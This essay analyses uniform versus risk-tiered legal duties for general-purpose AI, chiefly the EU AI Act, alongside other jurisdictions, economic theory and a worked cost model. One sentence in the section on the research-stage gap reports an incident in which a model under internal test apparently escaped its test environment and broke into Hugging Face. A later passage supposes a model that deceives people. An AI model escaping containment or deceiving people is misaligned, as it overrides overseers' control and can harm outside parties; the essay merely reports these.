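# Uniform obligations versus risk tiers in the regulation of general-purpose AI

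## Two ways of assigning legal duties to AI models

A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, and other companies can build it into their own products. Familiar examples are the large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The same model may summarise contracts in one product and tutor schoolchildren in another, and the company that trained it usually does not know all of these products in advance. Governments that want to regulate such models have to decide who owes which duties without that knowledge.

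Lawmakers can assign legal duties to AI models in two basic ways. Uniform obligations apply to every provider in scope, however dangerous or harmless its product looks. ("Provider" is the European term for the company that develops a model and puts it on the market under its own name.) A tiered law instead divides models, or the products that contain them, into classes called risk tiers, which determine how heavy the duties are. Driving licences work in a similar way, with stricter requirements for buses than for cars. The duties that apply even to the lowest tier are the baseline, or floor, and a tiered law can have a high floor, a low one or none.

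Sorting products into risk tiers requires someone to judge each product's risk, generally before it goes on sale. This ex ante assessment is difficult for general-purpose models, since much of their risk lies in uses that nobody has thought of yet.

Under a tiered system, some models will be placed in the wrong tier. A tier that is too low omits duties that the model's dangers would justify, leaving the public exposed to harm. A tier that is too high imposes unwarranted duties, which burden the provider and its customers and can lead the provider to abandon a product that others would have used. Some misclassification is deliberate. If the tier depends on something a company controls, such as the wording of a product description, the company can change it to reach a lower tier without reducing the risk, a practice known as strategic downgrading.

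A uniform law does not sort models into classes, so no model can be misclassified. However, it applies the same duties to a start-up's modest model and the strongest model in the world, and duties that suit one will probably not suit the other.

### What a tier can rest on

Legislators have used at least five things to sort AI, and the European Union's AI Act contains an example of each:

- Use. Software that sorts job applicants' CVs is "high-risk" in the EU whatever model runs inside it, as the European Commission's *AI Act* overview explains.
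- Training compute, meaning the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that went into training a model. The EU's line is 10^25, a one followed by 25 zeros.
- Tested capability. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, results on "indicators and benchmarks" can also put a model in the upper tier.
- Number of users. The Commission can take this into account when it moves a model up by its own decision, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the model rules.
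- Size of the developer. Amendments of 2026, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page reproduces in full, let smaller firms file simplified technical documentation for high-risk systems.

Among the criteria for risk tiers, use and capability are fairly directly connected to harm. Compute and user numbers are proxies, and developer size mostly measures who can afford to comply. Compute is convenient because a company knows the figure early and can record it, though it may not track capability well. Classifying by use also has a weakness, because "use" normally means the intended purpose that the provider declares.

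### The EU's ladder for systems

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. The four-level risk pyramid often used to describe the Act covers only AI systems, which are finished products such as a chatbot or a CV screener. The models inside those products have separate tiers with separate duties. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline that its research service keeps up to date, likewise describes the Act as regulating systems according to the risks they pose and general-purpose models according to their capabilities.

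| Class of system | What falls in it | Consequence | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Nine practices, such as social scoring and emotion recognition at work | Ban | 2 February 2025; for the ninth practice, 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk | Listed uses (CV-sorting, exam scoring, credit scoring) and safety parts of products that EU product law already covers | Rules on data quality, technical documentation and quality management; assessment before sale | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for products |
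| Transparency | Chatbots, generators of synthetic content, deepfakes | Tell people that they face AI; mark AI output | 2 August 2026, with some extra time for older generators |
| Minimal | Everything else | No duties specific to the class | – |

Legislators postponed the dates for high-risk systems in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law is dated 8 July 2026 and appeared in the Official Journal of the European Union on 24 July. It took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules would otherwise have started to apply. Secondary sources differ on when legislators adopted it. The Parliament's timeline gives 29 May, but that cannot be right, because a footnote in the regulation dates the Parliament's position to 16 June and the Council's decision to 29 June.

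According to the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the head of the law, delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities made the compliance burden "heavier than expected". The Parliament's timeline shows that the two European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and that by October 2026 they had published only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. A demanding upper tier depends on such standards and authorities, and the EU wrote the tier before they were in place.

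A smaller change in the same law affects which AI systems count as high-risk. A system can be high-risk because it is a "safety component" of a product, and the law's recitals explain that the old definition risked covering more systems than the risk justified. Legislators therefore tied the term to the provider's intended purpose and excluded systems that serve only convenience, efficiency or user assistance. A system whose failure would endanger health and safety still counts as a safety component. The change corrects for placing products in too high a tier, but it also makes classification depend more on what the provider declares.

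The EU's amending law, which narrowed a tier because it covered too much, also weakened a uniform duty. The original Act required every provider and deployer of AI systems to ensure that their staff were literate in AI. (A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its work.) According to the recitals, a stringent duty did not suit all providers and deployers and burdened smaller firms most. Since July they need only "take measures to support" literacy, and no longer have to guarantee any particular level of it.

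The newest prohibition covers systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks it if that is the system's intended purpose, or if the design makes such output "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and adequate safeguards are missing. Whether a general image generator is prohibited can therefore depend on how good its filters are, whatever its provider declares.

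### The EU's ladder for models

The Act sorts general-purpose models into two tiers. A model enters the lower tier if it counts as general-purpose, which the Act defines by "significant generality" and competence at a wide range of distinct tasks. Because this definition is vague, the Commission has added a compute threshold. A second European Commission *General FAQ*, on its guidelines for model providers, treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Training a model with a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns, takes roughly that much compute. The threshold is only indicative, so a model above it may be too narrow to qualify and a versatile model below it may still qualify. The guidelines do not bind the courts.

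Every provider on the ladder owes the baseline. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 53*, it must:

- keep technical documentation on the model, including its training, testing and evaluation results, and hand it to the authorities on request;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own legal duties;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
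- publish a summary of the content it trained the model on.

Providers from outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties if they release the model under a free licence and publish its weights, architecture and usage information, but they must still have a copyright policy and a public summary. Companies that only adapt someone else's model are mostly exempt. Under the Commission's guidelines, they become providers only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, and even then they have to document only what they changed.

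The upper tier covers models "with systemic risk". The legal definition, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page, ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities and to effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society that can spread at scale. Providers of these models must meet all the baseline duties, with no open-source exception, and four more. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level; track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the Commission's unit for these matters; and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

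Almost everything people would call safety work is required only in the upper tier. The baseline duties concern documentation, which is useful, but a provider in the lower tier can meet them without running any adversarial tests.

The legal criterion for the upper tier is high-impact capabilities, which the Commission explains as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 operations, unless the provider shows otherwise. The Commission must update this threshold when technology makes it out of date. It was 10^25 in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026.

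The European Commission's text of *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The notification may include arguments that the model, "exceptionally" and because of its specific characteristics, does not present systemic risks. The provider bears the burden of proof. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the extra duties end when it tells the provider. If it rejects them, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold. This sensibly prevents providers from delaying their duties by filing hopeless rebuttals.

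A model below the threshold moves to the upper tier only if the Commission designates it, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria are in an annex to the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*. They include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the compute, tests of capability and user numbers. The provider of a designated model can request a reassessment no sooner than six months after designation and must give new reasons. The Commission must also publish a list of upper-tier models and keep it current.

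The threshold is an automatic rule that is easy to apply and can be corrected for models on either side of it, but the corrections work only if people use them. A provider whose model is above the threshold has a strong incentive to present evidence that the model is harmless. But nobody at a company whose model is below it has a similar incentive to report that the model is dangerous, so the AI Office has to find that out for itself.

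It is also disputed when the risk tiers should begin to apply, because the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A legal commentary on the Chinese site 虎嗅网, *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), calls this a structural gap. It cites an incident in the summer of 2026 in which an OpenAI model under internal test got out of its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The gap is real but narrower than it looks, because the duty to notify can start before training ends, the duty to assess risks covers those that stem from development, and the Commission counts some internal use as placing a model on the market, for instance where a service to customers depends on it. The gap remains for models that are neither released nor used internally in such a way.

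### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on model providers have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the AI Office may now request information, request access to a model in order to evaluate it, require measures against risks, restrict or recall a model, and impose fines. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026). Commission officials describe these powers as a reserve for cases where "technical compliance dialogues" with providers are not enough.

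The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes that providers of models with systemic risk got questions about their Article 55 duties in addition to the common questions. The requests therefore had the same two tiers as the law. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

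### Other laws, other mixtures

American governments have also sorted models by compute, with a threshold ten times higher than the EU's. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set it at 10^26 operations. Smith, Stanley and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk* that the order required developers to report the results of tests they had run, while the EU requires them to run tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

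California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, uses the same threshold. It covers developers who have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, including compute from later retraining. All of these frontier developers must publish a report when they release a new model and must report critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Developers below the compute threshold have no duties under SB 53's safety rules, so the law is tiered, with almost no baseline duties for all developers.

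China's 2023 rules on generative AI services come much closer to uniformity. A company that offers such a service to the public must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities if the service could influence public opinion. Regulators have read that condition broadly, and the duties do not depend on compute. The rules still do not cover services that are not open to the public.

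Texas shows a legislature changing its mind. The first version of its AI bill, from late 2024, put duties of care on the developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems, much as Colorado's act of 2024 did. The Texas act that passed in 2025 dropped that class. Instead it forbids anyone to develop or deploy AI with the intent to do certain things, such as inciting self-harm or unlawfully discriminating. Even so, some of its provisions bind only government agencies, which makes a class out of who uses the system. (Colorado's legislators kept their high-risk class in 2025 but postponed the start of the act before any of its duties had applied.)

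None of these laws is purely tiered or purely uniform, and the label matters less than how much of a law's protection applies to every model and how much depends on the model's class. Suppose that a company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations, just short of the EU threshold, and that the model is as dangerous as those above it. In the EU the company must provide documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training data, but it does not have to carry out adversarial testing or report incidents unless the Commission designates the model. If the company releases the weights under a free licence, it does not have to provide the documentation either. California's SB 53 does not apply, because its threshold is more than ten times as high as the model's training compute. In China the company has to file before it opens the service to the public, as it would with a larger model. In Texas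 the bans on harmful intent apply in full, but they are of little help if the danger is unintended.

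## The arguments on each side and a model that compares them

The debate over AI law is mostly about how extensive every provider's obligations should be and what should determine which providers have more. Many of the positions date from 2023, when the European Parliament and the EU's member states had to reconcile their drafts of the AI Act and had not agreed on how to treat models like GPT-4. Negotiators often called these "foundation models", which here means the same as general-purpose AI models.

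### The case for tiers

During the negotiations, the think tank The Future Society proposed three tiers in *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* (2023). The bottom tier covered generative AI systems, meaning the finished products that companies build on top of a model. The middle tier covered ordinary general-purpose models ("Type I"), and the top tier covered cutting-edge ones ("Type II"). Type II providers would owe the full list of duties, Type I providers part of it, and makers of finished systems a smaller part still.

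The Future Society also counted the companies in each tier and found more than 400 providers of generative AI systems, about 14 of Type I models and about 10 of Type II models. Six companies provided both types of model, so roughly 18 companies made general-purpose models, and about ten of those would have faced the full list of obligations. A uniform law strict enough for those ten would put the same duties on hundreds of companies that, on this view, are much less likely to cause serious harm.

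The Future Society distinguished the tiers by the generality of a model's capabilities, which it thought predicted risk quite well. Training compute would serve as a proxy for generality until a better measure was available. The proposal depends heavily on this link between generality and risk. If a cheaper or narrower model can do the same damage, companies other than the ten at the top also matter.

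Lawyers make a similar case on the basis of proportionality, the principle that EU law should go no further than its aims require. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) compares the Act's four classes of AI system with a scheme that safety engineers use, which sorts risks into three bands. The law bans activities whose risks are intolerable. Other risks are tolerable only once the operator has made them "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that the expense of reducing them further would far outweigh the benefit. The rest are acceptable, and rules for them would be more burdensome than useful. The scheme is sensible if someone can tell which band a product belongs in, and it was designed for products with a known use.

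Another argument for tiers, which would hold even if compliance cost companies nothing, is that regulators have limited resources. An AI Office that received safety reports from 400 providers would probably read none of them well. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, describes how risk-based regulation became popular in Britain in the 1990s, when policymakers saw a crisis of over-regulation and wanted to put resources where they were most needed.

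### Google's objections

Google argued against much of this in its October 2023 paper, *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*. Negotiators were then discussing common requirements for all foundation models, with further duties for "very capable foundation models" and for "general purpose AI systems at scale". Google wanted them to reject the tier for systems at scale. It complained that nobody could say how a foundation model that was not very capable differed from a general-purpose system, so providers would face overlapping duties under unclear definitions.

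Google preferred a law with duties only for systems in high-risk uses, plus a code of practice for developers of the most advanced models. If legislators insisted on another tier, Google thought it should depend on tests of a model's output. The paper compares this to crash-testing cars rather than inspecting how the factory made them.

Some of Google's points against proxies are strong. A system with few users can do great harm if those users make decisions in a critical sector, and people with bad intentions will seek out a useful tool however unpopular it is. Nobody knows the number of users before release. Developers can also get surprisingly good performance from little compute by "distilling" a large model, which means training a small one on its behaviour.

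Another of its examples is weaker. Google imagines two models trained with the same compute, one of which is safer because its team checks the data for bias and keeps testing after release, while the other team does neither. But tiers determine which providers must do these checks, so they have to be based on the danger a model would pose without them. If good safeguards moved a model down a tier, its provider would no longer have to keep them.

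Google's preferred criterion is also hard to reconcile with its other demands. It wanted tests to decide the tier, but it called universal testing by outsiders disproportionate and wanted to leave the evaluation methods to voluntary codes. It conceded that benchmarks were at an early stage and that capability is not the same as risk. Under those terms, each company would have come close to choosing its own tier. In the end, legislators created no separate tier for scale.

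### Minimum standards for every model

Hacker, Engel and Mauer (2023) made the proposal closest to uniform duties. *Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models* suggests three layers of obligations. Minimum standards would apply to all large generative models. The rules for high-risk systems would apply only when somebody puts a model to a high-risk use. Further rules would require developers and the companies that build on their models to cooperate so that each can comply.

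Hacker explained the minimum standards to a committee of the German parliament. According to Hacker (2023), in *Expert Testimony on Generative AI*, they start with laws that bind developers anyway, on data protection, discrimination and product liability. Developers would also have to:

- report where their training data came from, how well the model performs, and any incidents with harmful content;
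- meet selected duties on data quality;
- protect the model against cyberattack;
- limit its environmental footprint;
- moderate its output, with a channel through which users and registered "trusted flaggers" could report harmful results and oblige the company to act.

This baseline is larger than the one the EU adopted, which leaves cybersecurity and incident reporting to the upper tier.

The list deliberately omits formal risk assessment. The European Parliament's draft of May 2023 would have required it for all foundation models, with independent experts involved. Hacker told the committee that this amounted to classifying every foundation model as high-risk, and that companies would spend their effort on "hypothetical risks that may never materialize". He also worried that only a few large companies could afford it, which would concentrate the market further.

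Hacker and his co-authors compare models with hardware. Product safety law requires aerospace standards only of the screws and bolts that go into spacecraft. The comparison works well for harms that arise inside a product, such as a biased hiring tool, because the company that makes the tool knows what it is for. It works badly when the danger comes from the user, because someone who wants help with a cyberattack can go to the model directly, with no product maker in between to check the model. Content moderation fills part of that gap, mostly after the harmful output has appeared.

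### Does a model have a risk at all?

Ebers, a professor of IT law at the University of Tartu, doubts that the EU AI Act's upper tier for general-purpose models belongs in a risk-based law. *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Ebers, 2024) starts from the Act's own definition of risk, the probability of a harm combined with its severity. One can at least try to estimate both for a CV filter, but a general-purpose model can end up in any industry, and Ebers thinks it difficult or even impossible to set precise standards for when its risks become "systemic". He argues that the Act defines systemic risk so broadly that a provider cannot tell which risks to reduce. He thinks a truly risk-based law would regulate applications rather than the technology itself.

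Ebers also considers the compute threshold arbitrary. He repeats the charge that France and Germany lobbied for a line that would keep their start-ups, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, below it. (The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body for technology companies, supported his research, as he discloses.)

The point about the definition is sound, but less follows from it than Ebers suggests. If nobody can estimate the probability of harm from a general-purpose model, nobody can be confident that the model is safe enough to leave unregulated. Fry, who similarly worries that some AI technologies pose deep uncertainty more than calculable risk, concludes that governments should examine risk categories critically and combine several regulatory instruments. The same premise could support a solid baseline of duties for all models at least as well as it supports having none.

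Ebers finds that the Act also puts some finished systems in too high a risk class and others in too low a one. A tool that removes duplicates from a dataset can count as high-risk because of the sector it serves, and its provider then has to document why it should be exempt. Robots that chat with elderly people in care are not classed as high-risk unless they are medical devices, even though they may affect their users' mental health. Ebers would prefer to assess each case on its facts, which would probably put fewer products in the wrong tier, but someone would have to pay for the assessments.

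### Regulating the developer

Another option is to sort companies instead of models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, offer a sample clause that covers anyone who spent more than an illustrative $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They expect any such rule to cover very few companies, since they count five to ten American firms at the frontier.

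Their main argument is that much of the danger does not come from any single model, so rules about individual models miss it. A foreign government might steal a secret algorithm from a careless developer, or an employee might sabotage the firm's safety systems. A company might also own a very capable agent that knows nothing about biological weapons and a much weaker model that knows about them, and the two could be dangerous together although neither is alone.

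Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier AI is more like banking than pharmaceuticals, because developers keep changing their models and the systems around them. American law regulates drugs one by one because a company usually cannot make a pill riskier after shipping it. It regulates banks largely as firms because a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe financial product dangerous overnight. A law aimed at models also has to define when a fine-tuned or recombined model counts as new, while a law aimed at developers can require regular reports on any major new capability in whatever the company is training or running.

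They raise two problems for any system of tiers. The first is that developers have an incentive to keep a model just below a compute threshold, and the many ways of counting compute give them room to do so. The second arises when a tier depends directly on dangerous properties. If heavy duties begin when a company discovers that its model deceives people, the company does best not to look, although the public currently relies on such companies to find this out. This complicates Google's suggestion that capability tests should decide the tier. One remedy would be to require every provider to run the tests, a uniform duty that the EU's baseline does not contain.

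A company could try to escape a spending threshold by splitting its budget among subsidiaries. Courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think that evasion by so few firms would be obvious. They take a different objection more seriously. If dangerous capabilities spread, a developer far behind the frontier could release a model that helps people make biological weapons, and the $1 billion threshold would not cover it. They admit they have no "very good answer" for how to regulate those models.

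The paper still proposes a tiered law that sorts firms and requires little or nothing of those below the line. It also allows for a mixture, in which the law covers a developer once it has trained a single model with more than 10^26 operations. California's SB 53, enacted two months after the paper, works roughly like that.

### What economic theory adds

Economists studied tiered rules long before anyone wanted to regulate AI. Brock and Evans (1985), in *The Economics of Regulatory Tiering*, asked when lighter rules for small firms make sense. In their framework, a regulator taxes firms to reduce a harm such as pollution, and collecting the tax costs both the firm and the agency money. Firms differ in how good their managers are. If compliance has economies of scale, so that it costs a large firm less per unit of output, tiered rules can be "Pareto-superior" to uniform ones, meaning that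 some people are better off and nobody is worse off.

Suppose an annual pollution report costs any firm €50,000 to prepare. Requiring it makes sense for a factory whose pollution does €5 million of damage a year, but not for a workshop that does €20,000. Much AI compliance also costs about the same regardless of scale, because a safety report takes about as long to write for a model with a thousand users as for one with a million. But a small AI developer, unlike a small workshop, could cause widespread harm by releasing a model that anyone can copy. Tiers based on firm size are therefore justified only where larger firms do more harm.

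Uniform rules also suffer from the regulator's lack of information. *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) compares safety rules, which apply before an accident, with liability, which makes the injurer pay afterwards. Without perfect information, the regulator fails to reduce risk by the right amount. A single standard is therefore too strict for some and too lenient for others, and misclassification causes much the same errors.

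Liability does not depend on the regulator's knowledge, but it fails when victims do not sue or the injurer cannot pay. Suppose a developer with €10 million in assets has a model with a 1 percent chance of causing €1 billion of damage. The expected harm is €10 million, but the developer can lose only its assets, so its expected loss is €100,000. It has reason to spend only about that much on prevention. If half of such accidents never reach a court, the figure falls to €50,000.

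Shavell concludes that neither liability nor regulation is necessarily better and that using both is generally an advantage. Under a tiered law, liability would therefore provide a second safeguard when a model is placed in too low a tier, provided that its developer could pay damages. In the companion paper, *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), Shavell judges that activities with significant hazards to health or the environment ought to face direct constraints. Catastrophic risks from AI seem to fall into this category, since the damage could exceed any developer's assets and victims might struggle to trace its source.

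The other relevant theory concerns rules that depend on something the legislator is not trying to regulate. Ito and Sallee (2018) study such rules for fuel economy in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*. Many countries set a lower target for heavier cars, so a manufacturer can comply either by making the engine more efficient or by making the car heavier. Extra weight burns more fuel and makes accidents worse. Japan's targets fall in steps as weight rises, and Ito and Sallee found that manufacturers there did add weight.

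Training compute is an attribute of this kind, but it differs from weight in that a developer who trains a smaller, less capable model to stay below the threshold has reduced the risk, which is part of the law's purpose. Avoidance does harm when the developer stays below the threshold without making the model less capable.

### Why a jump in duties invites avoidance

Most of this avoidance comes from the size of the jump at the threshold. Economists call such a jump a notch. Suppose each company's profit is highest at some preferred amount of training compute. Profit changes little near its maximum, so the loss from training too small a model grows roughly with the square of the shortfall. We measure compute in units that make the loss exactly equal to the square of the shortfall.

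Now suppose that duties costing D begin at a threshold T. A company whose preferred amount x is above T can train the model it wants and pay D, or stop just short of T and lose (x − T)². It loses less by stopping short when (x − T)² is less than D, which means x is less than √D above the threshold. If the duties cost 4, every company whose preferred amount is less than 2 units above the threshold will stop below it. Models therefore cluster just under the threshold, a pattern known as bunching, and a gap opens just above it.

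Because of the square root, this avoidance is hard to eliminate with lighter duties. If the cost fell from 4 to 1, companies up to 1 unit above the line would still have a reason to avoid it. Legislators could instead replace the jump of 4 with four jumps of 1, set well apart, so that no company would move by more than 1 unit. But if companies are spread evenly, twice as many of them would be avoiding a threshold. There would also be four boundaries to argue about, which gives some support to Google's complaint about too many layers.

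The EU also softens the jump in obligations at the threshold by letting the Commission move a model below it into the higher tier. A provider that stops just short of the threshold therefore can't be sure of avoiding the higher tier's obligations. A government could go further and publish no threshold at all. ARI (2026), a report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes the Trump administration as regularly preventing releases of frontier models on unspecified criteria. Developers can't bunch below a threshold they have never seen, but they can't plan for it either, and outsiders can't check whether the government treats similar models alike.

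### A worked example

All of these arguments depend partly on numbers that nobody knows, but an invented example can show how the numbers interact. The example has 100 AI models, 10 dangerous and 90 harmless. A law can impose no duties, baseline duties or strict duties on each model. Amounts could be in millions of euros.

| Per model | No duties | Baseline | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of compliance | 0 | 1 | 4 |
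| Expected harm, if the model is dangerous | 100 | 60 | 10 |
| Total for a dangerous model | 100 | 61 | 14 |
| Total for a harmless model | 0 | 1 | 4 |

Uniform strict duties cost 14 for each of the 10 dangerous models and 4 for each of the 90 harmless ones, a total of 500. Uniform baseline duties cost 61 for each dangerous model and 1 for each harmless one, a total of 700. The baseline total is higher because baseline duties, though cheap to comply with, leave most of the harm in place.

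For a tiered law, let f be the share of dangerous models that the regulator places in too low a tier, and p the share of harmless models that it places in too high a tier. If there are 10 dangerous models and 90 harmless ones, the law fails to apply strict duties to 10f of the dangerous models and applies them unnecessarily to 90p of the harmless ones.

If the lower tier has no baseline, an escaped dangerous model costs 100 and a correctly placed harmless one costs nothing:

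10(1 − f) × 14 + 10f × 100 + 90p × 4 = 140 + 860f + 360p

If the lower tier has a baseline, an escaped dangerous model costs 61, and each harmless model in the lower tier costs 1:

10(1 − f) × 14 + 10f × 61 + 90p × 4 + 90(1 − p) × 1 = 230 + 470f + 270p

With perfect sorting, tiers cost 140 without a baseline and 230 with one, far below either uniform law. The table below shows how quickly that advantage disappears when sorting is imperfect. It assumes that the regulator places one in ten harmless models in too high a tier (p = 0.1).

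| Share of dangerous models placed too low (f) | Tiers, no baseline | Tiers with baseline | Uniform strict | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 262 | 304 | 500 | Tiers, no baseline |
| 0.4 | 520 | 445 | 500 | Tiers with baseline |
| 0.6 | 692 | 539 | 500 | Uniform strict |

Adding a baseline to the tiers saves 39 (100 less 61) on each dangerous model in the lower tier and wastes 1 on each harmless one. With p = 0.1, the lower tier contains 81 harmless models, so the baseline reduces the total cost once 390f exceeds 81, at f of about 0.21. Compared with uniform strict duties, tiers with a baseline save 3 on each of those 81 models and lose 47 on each dangerous model in the lower tier. Uniform strict duties therefore become cheaper once 470f exceeds 243, at f of about 0.52.

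So a regulator can leave the lower tier free of duties if the share of dangerous models it misses, f, is less than a fifth. If f is between a fifth and a half, it needs baseline duties for that tier. If f is more than a half, it should drop the tiers and apply strict duties to everyone. Much of the disagreement between The Future Society and Google can be read as a disagreement about f, which is low if compute tracks danger as well as The Future Society thinks, but may be high if models trained with little compute can be as dangerous as Google says.

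Strategic downgrading raises f, the share of dangerous models that escape. Suppose the regulator would catch nine dangerous models in ten if providers were passive, but the providers of three of those nine adjust their compute or product descriptions to avoid being caught. Then f rises from 0.1 to 0.4. The total rises by 258 without a baseline and by 141 with one, so tiers with a baseline now have the lowest total of the laws compared.

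A baseline therefore makes each escape less costly to society and less attractive to the provider, who saves 3 instead of 4 by dropping a tier. Harmless models can drop a tier as well, and society gains when they do, since p falls and nobody is hurt. A regulator who sees many models just below the threshold should find out which of them are dangerous before becoming too alarmed. If every provider escaped, f would be 1 and p would be 0. The tiers without a baseline would then cost 1,000, the same as no law, and the tiers with one would cost 700, the same as a uniform baseline.

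### What drives the result

The most important assumption is that harm is fixed at the same figure for every dangerous model. If all the harm figures were ten times larger and costs were unchanged, uniform strict duties would become the cheapest law once the regulator missed about 5 percent of dangerous models. People who agree on how well the regulator sorts models can therefore still want different laws if only some of them fear catastrophe. The number of dangerous models also matters. If only one of the 100 models were dangerous, tiers without a baseline would be cheapest whatever the value of f.

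The result also depends on which dangerous models escape the strict tier. They may be borderline models, just below a threshold, that would do less damage than average. If the escaped models caused half the harm of the others at each level of duties, tiers with a baseline would beat uniform strict duties even if every dangerous model escaped. But the providers with the most to hide have the most reason to seek a lower tier, and if they succeed, the example understates the damage.

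The example treats classification as free, but in practice legal advice, capability tests and disputes all cost money. At f = 0.4, tiers with a baseline cost 55 less than uniform strict duties, or 0.55 less per model. If classifying a model cost 1, as much as the baseline duties, uniform strict duties would be cheaper. At f = 0.1, tiers without a baseline would keep their cost advantage until classification cost more than 2.38 per model. Ebers's case-by-case assessments would be worth their cost only if they were cheap or much more accurate than the Act's lists.

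The example also assumes that all 100 models exist under every law. Strict duties may instead drive some harmless models off the market, which is Hacker's worry about small developers. Suppose that each harmless model is worth 20 to the public, and that strict duties drive out one in ten of the harmless models they cover while the baseline drives out none. Uniform strict duties then remove nine harmless models, and their cost rises to 644 after subtracting the compliance costs that the departed providers no longer pay. The cost of tiers with a baseline at f = 0.6 rises only to about 553, so tiers are now the cheaper law even though the regulator misses most of the dangerous models.

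## Studies in which people sort AI systems into legal classes

In the worked example, the choice between tiers and uniform duties depended mainly on f and p, the shares of dangerous and harmless models that end up in the wrong tier. Some evidence on sorting errors comes from exercises in which people applied the EU's test for high-risk systems to real products. These products are finished AI systems, which the EU classifies by use, so the exercises are only indirect evidence about general-purpose models. But many of the systems are assistants built on a general-purpose model, and an assistant that will do almost any task with text is hard to classify by use.

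### The test applied to one assistant

Suppose a retailer's marketing team uses a chatbot built on a large language model to write shoe advertisements. Later, the personnel department gives the same chatbot 300 CVs and asks it for the ten best applicants.

The EU test has two routes into the high-risk class and one exemption. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) covers all three with many examples. One route is based on Annex I of the AI Act, which lists about 20 EU product laws. A system is high-risk under this route if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the law requires an independent body to check the product before sale. The retailer's chatbot is neither, so this route does not apply to it.

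A system can also be high-risk under Annex III, which names eight sensitive areas, including education, policing and employment. The Act gives a closed list of uses within each area, and a system is high-risk if its intended purpose includes one of them. Advertising shoes is not on the list, so the marketing team's use is not high-risk. Recruitment is listed, specifically including filtering applications and evaluating candidates. The European Commission regards human oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems, so a recruitment system stays in the class even if a human recruiter makes the final decision.

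Article 6(3) contains the exemption, which the Commission calls a filter. A provider may treat a listed system as not high-risk if at least one of four conditions holds:

- the system performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into fixed folders;
- it improves the result of work that a human has already completed;
- it detects patterns in past human decisions, or deviations from them, and does not replace the human assessment without proper review;
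- it performs a preparatory task for an assessment, such as looking up the relevant legal provisions.

The provider does not have to show separately that the system is safe. However, the exemption never applies if the system profiles people, meaning that it automatically processes personal data to evaluate something about them, such as their likely performance at work. Picking the ten best applicants from 300 CVs is profiling, so the personnel department's use is high-risk.

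Small changes in the task can change the result. The table applies the Commission's recruitment examples to the retailer's chatbot.

| What the chatbot does | Class under the draft | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Writes advertisements that present the retailer as a good employer | Not high-risk | No specific vacancy |
| Uses personal data to choose which social media users see a vacancy | High-risk | Affects who learns of the job |
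| Writes a job description from tasks and qualifications that a recruiter has listed | Listed but exempt | Narrow procedural task |
| Works out the necessary qualifications itself | High-risk | Affects who can succeed |
| Puts CVs into a searchable database | Listed but exempt | Narrow procedural task |
| Scores CVs and proposes a shortlist | High-risk | Evaluates candidates |
| Helps a job-seeker adapt a CV to a vacancy | Not high-risk | The candidate controls it, not the employer |

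The model does nearly the same work in the last two tasks, comparing a CV with a job description. The tasks fall into different classes because of who is asking and how the answer is used.

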